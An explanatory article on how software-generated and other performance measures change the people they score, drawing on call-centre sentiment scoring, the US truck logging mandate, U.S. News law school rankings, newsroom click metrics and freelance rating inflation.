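# How AI-generated performance measures change the work and the workers they measure

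## What happens when people are measured by software

Many employers use software to record what their staff do and turn the record into a number that influences pay, shifts or dismissal. Call centres are among the older examples. In a survey of UK telecoms and finance call centres, 81.3% of respondents had every call recorded (Pannini and Benassi, 2026, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*). A program then typically analyses the recording for sentiment, meaning the emotion in a voice or a choice of words. Union representatives say the score can change a British telecoms agent's variable pay by up to 40%. Workers describe scores that drop without explanation, and they cannot look up the criteria.

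A score like this is a performance measure, which is a number, grade or rank that someone uses to judge how well a person or organisation works. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. The company wants customers who get their problem fixed and stay, but it has only a sound recording to judge by.

An AI-generated score is any performance measure that software computes from recorded activity, whether it uses fixed rules, a trained model or a language model acting as judge. The definition is wide because people respond to how a score affects their pay, and a simple tally can affect pay as much as a neural network can. Scoring is one part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline work.

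### How a score is made

The first step is to record the work. The phone system stores the audio and the start and end times of each call, and the agent's computer logs clicks and idle time. Anything no device captures, such as the ten minutes an experienced agent spends helping a new colleague, is permanently left out.

Software then reduces the record to features, which are quantities it can use in calculations, such as average call length, seconds of silence, how often the agent interrupts, and whether a required phrase occurs. These features already involve interpretation, since silence may mean that the agent is lost or that the customer has gone to find a bill.

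Next, the software combines the features into one score. Sociologists call this kind of step commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. The simplest method is a fixed rule that gives each feature a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent gets 90 for speed and 60 for tone, and a second gets 60 for speed and 95 for tone. If speed counts for 60% and tone for 40%, the first agent scores 78 and the second 74. If each counts for half, the first scores 75 and the second 77.5, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent's work has changed. A trained model also has weights, but they are hidden. Its developers might train it on thousands of calls that supervisors have graded, so that it predicts the grade a supervisor would give a new call and reproduces the supervisors' blind spots as well as their skill.

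The figure means little until the employer compares it with something, either a fixed threshold or other agents' figures. If the threshold for a bonus is 76, the first agent in the example gets the bonus under one set of weights and the second agent gets it under the other. Comparing agents with each other affects behaviour differently. If every agent speeds up by a tenth, nobody rises in the ranking, but anyone who had kept the old pace would have fallen.

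Last, the employer attaches a consequence to the score. A supervisor may glance at it before talking with the agent about training, or it may feed directly into payroll. The agent has different reasons to care about the score in each case, even when it is calculated the same way.

### Reactivity and Goodhart's law

People tend to change their behaviour when someone measures them. Social scientists call this reactivity, and they call a measure reactive when it changes what it measures. The American psychologist Donald Campbell discussed the problem in a 1957 paper on the validity of experiments in social settings. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a film reduces prejudice might hand out a questionnaire before the screening. The questionnaire alerts people to the subject, so they watch the film differently, and their answers afterwards may be a poor guide to how the film affects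 audiences who never saw a questionnaire.

Researchers treat reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behavior when they are measured, as a flaw, and much of experimental design is meant to avoid it. Managers, however, measure people in order to change their behavior. A company that scores calls wants its agents to work differently, and it would have wasted its money if they carried on as before. Similarly, a government publishes hospital infection rates in the hope that hospital staff will wash their hands more.

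The two readings conflict because organisations usually want to use one number both to push people and to learn which agents are good and whether the new script works. The harder they push people with the number, the less reliable it becomes as information. Sometimes the measure becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy because people's reactions make its assumptions come true. The number then looks accurate regardless of how good the original measurement was.

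This conflict is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The law is now generally used in a broader sense, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The number of calls an agent completes in a day may be a fair sign of skill before pay depends on it, since agents who know the product finish sooner. Once pay depends on the count, agents also have a reason to finish sooner by rushing customers off the line. Good and bad agents can both do this, so the count no longer separates them.

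The law describes a tendency, without specifying how quickly a measure becomes unreliable. Where the only way to raise a number is to do the work properly, the number can remain a reliable target for a long time. It is therefore useful to know how many other ways a worker has to raise a particular score, and how much those ways harm the people the work is for.

### Why effort moves to what counts

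Suppose a call agent has 450 minutes of phone time a day. Careful calls take 9 minutes each, so the agent handles 50 and solves 50 problems. Quick calls take 5 minutes each, so the agent handles 90, but half of them fail and the agent solves only 45 problems. Switching from careful to quick calls raises a score that counts calls by 80% but reduces the number of solved problems by 10%.

On the dashboard this looks like the best quarter in years. The 45 customers whose calls failed may well call again, and each repeat call would add to an agent's count. But the result depends on the failure rate. Ninety quick calls solve more than 50 problems if fewer than about 44% of them fail. If only a third failed, the agent would solve 60, and the push for speed would have been good management. The call count is 90 in either case, so a manager who sees only the count cannot tell whether the quicker calls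 solved more problems or fewer.

The general argument comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Earlier theory had mostly treated effort as a single quantity, so the main drawback of strong incentives was risk, because a worker whose pay depends on a noisy measure can lose income through bad luck. When the worker has several tasks, strong incentives have a second drawback, which is that paying for one task leads the worker to take time and attention from the others.

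A simplified case with two tasks shows how it works. The employer can measure the first task and pays a bonus *b* for each unit of it. The second leaves no trace in the data, but workers do a certain amount of it anyway on a flat wage, out of interest or habit or professional pride. An extra unit of the first task is worth *V₁* to the employer and an extra unit of the second is worth *V₂*. Every unit of effort that the bonus draws into the first task pulls *k* units out of the second. If the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus is

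*b = V₁ − kV₂*

Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth £10 to the employer and a unit of the unmeasured task £12. If each extra measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the employer should pay a bonus of £4 per measured unit, not the £10 that a naive calculation would suggest. If the displacement is one for one, the formula gives minus £2, so the employer does better with a fixed wage than with any positive bonus. When workers dislike risk, a noisier measure reduces a positive bonus further.

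Economists had found it odd that so many firms pay flat salaries when they could pay by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can account for fixed wages "even when good, objective output measures are available" and workers respond strongly to incentives. Paying by results can backfire because workers respond so strongly. In the call example, the company wants problems solved, but paying per call would get it 40 more calls and five fewer solutions.

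The same formula also covers cases where scoring helps because one task supports another. For example, an agent who gets a bonus for writing clear notes after each call may find the next call with that customer easier to handle well. Then *k* is negative, and the employer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself. Whether a given score does damage therefore depends on facts about the job that have to be learned by observation.

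### Electronic logs in American trucks

American truck drivers are a large-scale, real-world example. Federal rules limit their working and driving hours because tired drivers are dangerous. Paper logbooks were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, whose automatic records of driving time are much harder to falsify. Two years earlier the department had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

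*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined how drivers responded to the rule. The researchers compared changes in violations and crashes at small carriers with changes at eight of the largest carriers, which had installed the devices years before, so the rule changed little for them. Anything that affects the whole industry alike, such as a hard winter, should cancel out in this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences. The data covered four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' summary of the study, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

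The rule improved compliance with the hours limits it measured. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier article by the same three researchers in the trade magazine MHL News, gives the raw counts. Before the rule, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share dropped to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. These drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from an average of 248 a week to 356, an increase of about 44%, compared with 6.5% at large carriers. Weekly accidents rose by 11.6% among owner-operators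 and fell at large carriers by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

The likely reason is pay, since most for-hire interstate drivers earn according to how much they produce. Drivers who used to work an extra hour or two off the books now have to cover those miles within the legal day, and one way to do that is to drive faster. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for when a crackdown on one kind of violation increases another. The multitask argument describes the same effect, because the device made drivers' hours easier to monitor but not the way they drove. The device used no trained model and simply recorded hours in a way that drivers could not easily falsify.

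The fall in hours violations is hard to dispute. The rise in unsafe driving is large, and in the magazine article the researchers treat it as a possible explanation for the lack of a safety gain. The crash result is the least certain of the three, since the researchers say only that crashes "may have risen", and their data end less than nine months after the rule took effect. Growth in the number of small trucking firms could also raise their combined accidents. The researchers adjusted for this with registration records and an index of freight volume, and small carriers still showed no improvement relative to large ones.

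The transport department later reported to Congress that the share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021. It could not determine how the logs had affected safety, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a trade-press account of the report. By then the government had also changed the hours rules, suspended them for some pandemic deliveries, and set up a drug and alcohol database for drivers, and the department could not separate the effects of these changes from those of the logs.

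An analyst in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepted the crash findings but found that speeding violations were falling across the industry as a whole. He attributed this to carriers often buying the logging device as part of a wider tracking system that also sends the truck's speed to the office, which leads drivers who know this to slow down. If he is right, the two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Drivers whose speed was monitored along with their hours had less room to speed to make up for limited hours, whereas an owner-operator with one truck has no back office monitoring his speed.

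### How common the software is

The best international figures come from an employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the polling company Ipsos carried out the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and that mid-level managers at 6,047 firms answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, from drawing up rotas to tracking fatigue and keeping a performance leaderboard. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* puts the share of firms with at least one of these uses at 90% in the United States, 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

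Those totals make America and Europe look fairly similar. The individual uses do not. Stan gives these shares of firms, with the four European countries taken together:

| Use of software | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |
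| Show a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

In Japan, 1% of firms use software to sanction workers. American firms also use more of the tools than European ones. More than three quarters of the US managers reported that their firms use ten or more of the 15 tools, while a European firm typically uses three to five. A French company with a rota program counts as an adopter, as does an American one that scores calls, times tasks and issues automatic warnings.

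Stan reports that the OECD attributes the transatlantic gap to regulation. The OECD's own brief is more cautious about why firms avoid the more intrusive and consequential tools. It mentions the law, the attitudes of firms and workers, and the habit of negotiating with staff. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these possible causes. The cause hardly matters for the American figures, because most firms there have linked software to punishment, and reactivity should be strongest under that condition.

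Many of these tools are not AI in the ordinary sense. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the survey's full write-up, defines algorithmic management as software that "may include" AI. The OECD brief describes the tools as "not necessarily AI-powered" and counts the collection of data about workers even when no program processes the data. It acknowledges that this broad definition raises the adoption figures. Stan's article goes further and says that most of the tools are not AI. The distinction matters legally because a law written for AI may not cover a spreadsheet that does the same job.

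Managers who use the software mostly like it, and 60% say it has improved their decisions. But 27% say they can't follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations, even though they are supposed to explain scores to the workers who get them.

The numbers are lower when employees answer instead of managers. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), the EU agency Eurofound analysed a 2024 survey of working conditions. In that survey, 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their hours. These figures are compatible with the managers' answers, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses a tool on anyone, and some employees may not know that a program monitors them. Eurofound also found that, of the three uses, performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poorer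 health and well-being, and that people in already strained jobs reported more exhaustion when a program monitored them. These are correlations, and employers may choose to monitor the jobs that were already hardest.

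## Law school rankings and newsroom click counts

Measurement also changes whole organisations, and the best-known study of this is of American law schools. The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked these schools since 1990, using a fixed formula and no trained model. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how the ranking affected the schools and used this to develop a general account of how public measures change the things they measure.

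Espeland and Sauder interviewed 136 administrators and professors, visited seven law schools, and used admissions statistics and press accounts. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006), which drew on the same line of research, describes the interviewees as deans, admissions and careers directors, and faculty from more than 50 schools. Unlike admissions tables, interviews can show why a dean moved money from one budget to another. But most of the interviewees disliked the ranking, and some may have blamed it for decisions they would have made anyway. Sauder and Lancaster's statistics, which cover 1996 to 2003, are a useful check on the administrators' accounts.

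At the time, a school's score was based 40% on surveys of its reputation, 25% on the selectivity of its admissions, 20% on its graduates' success in finding work and 15% on its faculty resources. U.S. News added up the points and rescaled them so that the top school had 100. If Yale had the top score of 22 points and Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's final score was 47.3. Until 2003 the magazine gave numbered places only to the top 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers.

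### How a ranking can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. Espeland and Sauder found four ways a law school ranking can be self-fulfilling.

Outsiders may treat tiny differences between schools as meaningful. Most schools' scores lie close together, so a small change in one school's figures, or in a neighbour's, can move it several places. Sauder and Lancaster found that about 68% of the top 50 schools changed rank in a typical year, mostly because of differences too small to be statistically meaningful. Applicants still respond to these changes. Espeland and Sauder report that when two elite schools that often admitted the same students swapped places in the ranking, those students' preference switched too. In Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law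 Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), a columnist recalls looking up the ranking some 30 years ago and choosing the highest-placed school that had offered admission.

Sauder and Lancaster measured how prospective students responded to law school rankings by comparing each school with itself in other years, so fixed features such as location could not explain the result. For each place a top-50 school gained, it received nearly 19 more applications. The share of applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, rose by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 points.

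A ranking may also influence the reputation surveys that go into the next one. U.S. News asks deans and professors to rate schools across the country, but few know more than a handful well, so they may rely on last year's rank for the rest. If they do, a school that falls for a trivial reason will get lower ratings and fall again.

This second mechanism has the weakest support. The law professor Richard Schmalbeck tested it in 2001 and found, according to Sauder and Lancaster's summary, that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the following year's survey. Recent figures look similar. In 2025 Harvard ranked sixth overall with a score of 4.7 out of 5 from its academic peers, according to Tipping the Scales' *Major Changes Across New US News Law School Ranking*. Its peer score was again 4.7 in the next edition, level with Yale and behind only Stanford, according to TaxProf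 Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026). Berkeley ranked fifth by peer score and sixteenth overall. A test of only the following year's scores could still miss a slow drift over decades.

The third mechanism is money. Some universities consider rank when they divide their budget among departments or decide whether to keep a dean. A law school that falls in the rankings may then have less to spend on professors, which lowers its score for resources and makes the fall look deserved. A university president might instead respond to a drop by giving the school more money.

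Finally, schools may remake themselves to fit the formula. Its weights favor one kind of good law school, which is selective and well known to academics elsewhere. A school that has long taught working adults in the evening, or trained lawyers for a poor region, scores badly. If it raises its admission standards to climb the ranking, it becomes more like the schools the formula favors. The ranking will then seem more accurate, although it never measured what the school used to do well.

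### What a common scale leaves out

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, which also turns a call agent's speed and tone into one score. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) treats it as a form of power, because whoever chooses the metric also decides which differences count.

Putting schools on one scale discards most of what people know about them. This is partly the purpose, since an applicant cannot visit 180 schools, and a number is easy to remember and pass on. But people pass it on without the context that would help others interpret it. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants that the ranking left out things students care about, including teaching quality and faculty diversity.

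A common scale also creates an exact order where there had been only loose groups. Lawyers had always known that some schools had more prestige than others, but nobody could have said that one was 23rd and another 28th. Sauder and Lancaster estimated the underlying scores and found that they roughly followed a bell curve, with most schools near the middle. U.S. News put its tier boundaries in that middle range, so two schools with nearly identical scores could end up in different tiers, while schools further apart shared one. Of the 130 schools that did not stay in the top 50 throughout the period, only 29 kept the same tier the whole time.

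Exact numbers also lead people to question how they were calculated. Critics asked why reputation should make up 40% of quality, or the number of books in the library 0.75%. The law professor Jeffrey Stake built a website where users could set their own weights, and small changes reordered the list. Klein and Hamilton found in 1998 that the median LSAT score of a school's new students explained 90% of the differences in rank, so the other factors mattered much less than their official weights implied. This scepticism did not make the ranking less powerful, but it may have made manipulation easier to justify, since a dean who considers a number arbitrary has little reason to feel guilty about adjusting it.

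### How the schools responded

Espeland and Sauder sorted the schools' responses into three kinds, which are reallocation, redefinition and gaming.

Reallocation means moving money, time or effort toward what the measure counts. *Rating the Rankings*, a 2009 article by Sauder and Espeland in the magazine *Contexts*, reports that many law schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for people who might fill in the reputation survey. One dean threw other schools' brochures into the recycling. Most administrators would rather have spent the money on teaching or scholarships, but they thought it too risky to stop sending their own brochures.

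Schools also shifted scholarship money from applicants who needed financial help to applicants with high test scores. The formula used the median LSAT score of the entering class, so a school with a median of 160 gains about as much from a student with 163 as from one with 175, because both scores are above the median. An applicant with 158 does nothing to raise the median, however promising the rest of the application. The scholarship that attracts the student with 163 may use money that a poorer student with 158 would have needed in order to attend.

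Redefinition means changing what a job or organisation is taken to be so that it fits the measure. The clearest case is the careers office, whose staff used to advise students and build relationships with employers. Once the employment rate affected the ranking, they spent much of their time tracking down every graduate to find out who had a job. Some told Sauder and Espeland about a conflict of interest. A student might do better to wait for a suitable offer, but the school's figures would look better if the student accepted the first one before the reporting deadline. Staff who failed to raise the figures could lose their jobs.

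Gaming means raising the number without improving what it is meant to represent. Law schools could do this through part-time programmes, because the U.S. News formula at that time counted only full-time students. Suppose a school admits nine students with LSAT scores of 154, 155, 156, 158, 160, 161, 163, 165 and 168, so the median is 160. If it moves the three lowest scorers to its part-time evening programme, the median of the remaining six is 162, even though the school has admitted the same nine people.

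Some schools also briefly hired their own unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed. Some encouraged applications from candidates who had no chance of admission, because rejecting them made the school look more selective. U.S. News calculated student-faculty ratios in the autumn, so some schools pressed professors to take leave in the spring. One college, trying to improve its undergraduate ranking, offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave money.

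The three responses can be hard to tell apart. A law school may phone a graduate to help with a job search, to complete its statistics, or to do both. The interviews are good evidence that all these practices existed, but they cannot show how common each was.

### Why schools could not ignore the ranking

Organisations often comply with outside demands only on paper, which sociologists call decoupling. A school, for example, can write a new policy and file a report every year while its teachers carry on as before. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools did not respond to the ranking this way, even though almost all their deans objected to it.

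Their answer uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of discipline, in which people who know that others may be watching learn to police themselves. Anyone could look up a school's rank at any time. The ranking also set a standard that made every school appear ahead or behind, and staff began to judge themselves by it. One dean told the researchers that "almost everything we do now" began with the question of how it would affect the ranking.

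Sauder and Espeland argue that anxiety about falling, the appeal of rising, and even resistance made people at law schools more involved with the rankings. An administrator who wants to criticise or game the ranking has to learn how the formula works and follow it closely. Each dean had good reason to care about rank as long as applicants and employers did, because refusing to compete would have hurt the school without making the ranking less popular.

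Business schools had somewhat more freedom because about half a dozen prominent publications ranked them, and the lists disagreed. A fall in one meant less when another showed a rise, and a school could advertise the list that best suited its strengths. In *Rating the Rankings*, Sauder and Espeland reluctantly recommend more rankings as a partial remedy for the harm rankings do. Still, Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1996 study by Elsbach and Kramer in which even small changes in rank caused identity crises at business schools.

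### How large the effects were

Some administrators feared a "vicious cycle" in which a fall in rank brings weaker applicants, who bring a further fall. Sauder and Lancaster found such a loop, but it appears to be weak. A one-point rise in the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more improved a top-50 school's next rank by 0.47 of a place, and a fall of one place reduced that share by 0.13 points. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that a one-place fall leads to a further fall of about 0.06 of a place. Even a ten-place fall would lead to a further fall of only about 0.6 of a place.

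So applications alone could hardly have sent a school into a spiral. The estimate leaves out employers, donors and university budgets, which might strengthen the loop. Sauder and Lancaster's example of a single school also shows a modest difference. After the University of Akron rose from the fourth tier to the third in 2000, its applications increased by 8%, compared with an average of 5% at schools that stayed in the fourth tier.

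Other researchers doubt that U.S. News changed the order of schools much. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* describes a study in which three law professors found little movement between the broad levels of the hierarchy since the 1920s. They also found that schools competed for position long before the magazine began ranking them, sometimes by methods that critics now blame on rankings. That is a serious objection to attributing all the competition to U.S. News. The stability is harder to interpret, because the order would stay the same whether the ranking simply recorded an old hierarchy or helped the leading schools remain on top. Neither possibility rules out changes inside the schools, such as the shift in scholarships from poorer students to higher scorers.

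A minority of deans thought the ranking did more good than harm. One told the researchers that a dean could once "pontificate" about a programme and nobody could check, and that numbers had made this harder. Applicants were about to spend a great deal of money and had few other ways to compare schools. The interviews were about how administrators do their jobs, so they don't show how the ranking benefited applicants.

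### The boycott and the new formula

In 2022 Yale Law School stopped giving data to U.S. News. Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026) reports that dozens of schools followed, and that Yale's dean at the time, Heather Gerken, said flaws in the ranking encouraged unhealthy behaviour by law schools and their deans. Yale publicly complained that the ranking punished public-interest work. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) called this complaint disingenuous, arguing that schools could do more for public-interest careers by not leaving students with six-figure debts.

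The schools had some leverage because the formula used private information, such as how much they spent per student. U.S. News responded by switching to its own surveys and public data, including figures that schools must report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. A school can therefore refuse to cooperate and still be ranked. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported that Penn ranked fourth in 2026, in the fourth edition since it announced that it would stop submitting data.

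The weights changed too. The 2026 figures come from Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026), except the small weight on libraries, which is from TaxProf Blog (2026).

| Part of the score | Espeland and Sauder's study | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity of admissions | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and passing the bar exam | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

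Most of the weight in the rankings has moved from the students a school admits to what happens to them afterwards. Admission test scores now count for only 5%, so a school gains less directly from paying for a higher median. It may still gain indirectly if students who do well on the LSAT also do well on the bar exam, which graduates must usually pass to practise law. But a school can also raise its bar results by teaching better, which could not raise the LSAT scores students earned before they arrived.

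Schools can still manipulate their employment rates. Under the 2026 rules, TaxProf Blog reports, a graduate in a full-time, long-term fellowship funded by the school earns full credit if the role requires a law degree or bar passage. Graduates who go on to further study also earn full credit. This partly answers Yale's complaint, since a school can now fund a graduate to work at a legal aid office without losing points. But a rich school can also raise its employment rate by funding more fellowships. A fellowship costs more than the brief jobs that schools once gave to unemployed graduates, and it gives the fellow legal experience, but the formula gives the same credit whether the school created the post for the public's benefit or for its own rank. Schools have a harder time working out how much credit lesser jobs earn, because U.S. News does not disclose the weights it gives to 45 types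 of employment.

The new list changes more from year to year than the old one did. Stanford tied with Yale for first place from 2023 to 2025, then took first place alone in 2026. The same 14 schools had filled the top 14 places for decades, but 2026 was the fifth year in a row in which they did not. Sixteen public law schools in the top 50 lost a combined 64 places in 2026. One likely reason is that reputations change slowly, while job results depend on a few hundred graduates. In a class of 200, four more graduates without work lower the employment rate by two percentage points. U.S. News averages two graduating classes, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. Tobin (2024) pointed out in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* that the change of formula itself made some schools significantly "better" or "worse" overnight.

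What the new formula rewards is clearer than how far schools have changed to suit it. The Bloomberg Law columnist David Lat says deans still have to care about rank because it affects applications and hiring, especially at schools that employers elsewhere have never heard of. As an example of what a school can gain, he cites Texas A&M, which is now 22nd and, by his recollection, was unranked about a decade ago. He expects the climb to change how people see the school.

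In *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, the law professors Frye and Ryan compared a decade of U.S. News lists with their own ranking, based on where the students with the strongest credentials chose to enrol. They concluded that the magazine's scores had become dramatically less important to applicants and perhaps irrelevant, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren’t Useful Anymore to Applicants* (2024). This does not contradict Sauder and Lancaster, whose data end in 2003. But students who ignore the latest list may still be following a hierarchy that earlier lists helped to fix in people's minds. Lat suspects that Yale is an example. He says most people would probably have named Harvard as the best law school in the country before U.S. News existed.

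### Clicks in New York and Paris

Law schools across the United States reacted to one ranking in broadly similar ways, but the sociologist Angèle Christin found that a number can affect newsrooms differently even when people in each take it seriously. She spent several years shadowing web journalists and editors in New York and Paris and interviewing them repeatedly, according to her article for LSE (2015). The fieldwork for her book, *Metrics at Work* (2020), lasted four years and included more than 100 interviews.

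Newsrooms on both sides of the Atlantic had software that showed how many people were reading each article and how long they stayed. Editors of print newspapers had only sales figures for the whole issue and their own sense of which stories were good. Click counts let editors compare a war report with a restaurant review. Christin told Stanford News (2018) that a single metric now applied to articles nobody could previously compare, and that this changed the hierarchy among journalists. Espeland and Sauder saw the same process of commensuration in law schools, but in newsrooms it happens continuously rather than once a year.

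In *Counting Clicks*, Christin (2018) compared two news websites, one in New York and one in Paris. In New York, editors relied heavily on click counts and often set traffic goals, while staff writers paid less attention to the numbers and did not let them affect how they saw themselves as journalists. According to a summary by The Society Pages, the pattern was reversed in Paris. Editors there gave the numbers less importance and sometimes described heavy reliance on them as a threat to journalistic integrity, while writers closely watched how their articles were doing. Some writers said that a high or low number affected their mood or their choice of what to report.

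Christin attributes the contrast to the two countries' different histories of journalism. American journalists developed strong professional norms, including objectivity, and their newsrooms divided the work clearly. Editors had to think about advertising, so they worried about traffic. Writers could leave that to them and look to other journalists to judge whether a story was good.

French journalism developed closer to politics and literature than American journalism did, and its writers expected to take part in public debate. They could see a large audience as a sign that the public was listening, rather than as a source of advertising income, and a low count could feel like a judgment of their importance. Editors who disliked commercial pressure were also reluctant to set rules about traffic, so writers had to decide for themselves how much the numbers mattered. They had fewer orders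 to follow than their American colleagues but were more preoccupied with the count.

Two websites cannot represent two countries, and some of the difference may come from the people who ran them, though Christin's wider fieldwork makes it less likely that this explains all of it. Her findings also complicate the economists' account of incentives, in which people shift their effort because a measure affects their pay. Some of the Parisian writers changed what they covered because of what a click meant to them. The New York writers' detachment may have depended on how their employer used the data, since a writer whose income depends on page views has a reason to watch them that professional pride may not outweigh. When Christin (2014) wrote about clicks for Nieman Lab, a journalism site, many publications were introducing bonuses based on traffic, and she warned that no single way of handling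 metrics would suit every newsroom.

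## Freelance marketplaces and the move from star ratings to a hidden score

Freelancers who find work online usually depend on a score more directly than journalists depend on clicks. A client who needs a programmer or translator searches a marketplace of strangers and chooses partly by the ratings earlier clients left, so a freelancer with poor ratings may not get hired at all. Companies that run these sites have changed their rating systems more than once because clients and freelancers adapted to each version.

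### How almost everyone came to have five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) tracked ratings on a large online labour market over about ten years. After each job, the client gave the freelancer one to five stars for each of six qualities, such as skill and communication, and the site combined these into one score using fixed weights. A freelancer's reputation was the average of these scores over past jobs, with expensive jobs counting for more. Freelancers also rated clients. To discourage revenge ratings, the site showed neither rating until both sides had submitted theirs or 14 days had passed.

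The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings below three stars, which nearly 30% of jobs had once received, almost disappeared. Average ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces studied, including a rival freelance site and a home-sharing site.

Ratings may have risen because freelancers became more skilled or because the site became better at matching them with clients. Another possible cause is rating inflation, in which clients give higher ratings for the same quality of work. To tell these explanations apart, Filippas and colleagues needed another measure of client satisfaction that clients had less reason to inflate.

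In an experiment that began in April 2013, a freelance marketplace asked clients whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to other clients. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Among clients who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no clients said privately that they would rehire a freelancer but gave a low public rating. In June 2014 the company replaced the question with a private rating from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private rating fell, while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly.

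The private answers came too late to explain a rise that was fastest in 2007, so the researchers also used clients' written comments. They trained a model on 1,492 early reviews to predict star ratings from the comments' wording, then applied it to later reviews. By the early clients' standards, comments from the start of 2016 would have earned an average of 4.25 stars, up from 3.96 ten years before, but clients actually gave 4.86. Warmer comments did not account for 0.61 of the total 0.90-star rise, so about two thirds of the rise was inflation. With a model trained on a larger set of later reviews, the estimated share was 57%.

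As a simpler check, the researchers looked for identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015, such as "would hire again" or "terrible". The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average in 2015, about half of the overall rise between those years. All these estimates depend on words having kept their meaning. If clients also became more generous with praise, the true inflation was greater. Clients do seem to have become more generous, since their private ratings fell while their comments became more positive.

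### Why clients avoid giving bad ratings

The researchers' explanation is that a bad rating also costs the person who gives it. The freelancer may complain or refuse further work, and the client may feel guilty about harming someone's income. In their model, *b* is what a client gains from being honest, *Δw* is the pay a freelancer loses through a bad rating, and *c* is the fraction of that loss that comes back to the client. After a bad job, the client gives a good rating anyway if

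*b ≤ c × Δw*

Suppose a bad rating would cost the freelancer $200 in future pay, and the client minds this as much as losing $20 themselves. The client will then give an honest bad rating only if honesty is worth more than $20 to them.

A four-star rating is harmless when many freelancers have three or four stars, but it makes a freelancer look like a risk once nearly everyone has five. Clients who would once have given a four therefore give a five, which raises the average and makes a four look even worse.

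The equations in the 2019 paper capture only part of this process because they allow just two ratings, good and bad. Suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 90% of their jobs and the rest at 50%, and clients pay what they expect the work to be worth. If every client rates honestly, freelancers with a good rating earn more per job than those with a bad one, by 19% of the value of a successful job. If nearly every client praises bad work, a good rating carries less information and the difference shrinks to about 13%. With only two ratings, lying therefore becomes less tempting as it spreads. The equations explain why many bad jobs get good ratings, but the long rise in ratings makes more sense on a finer scale, where a four can go from being a good rating to a bad one.

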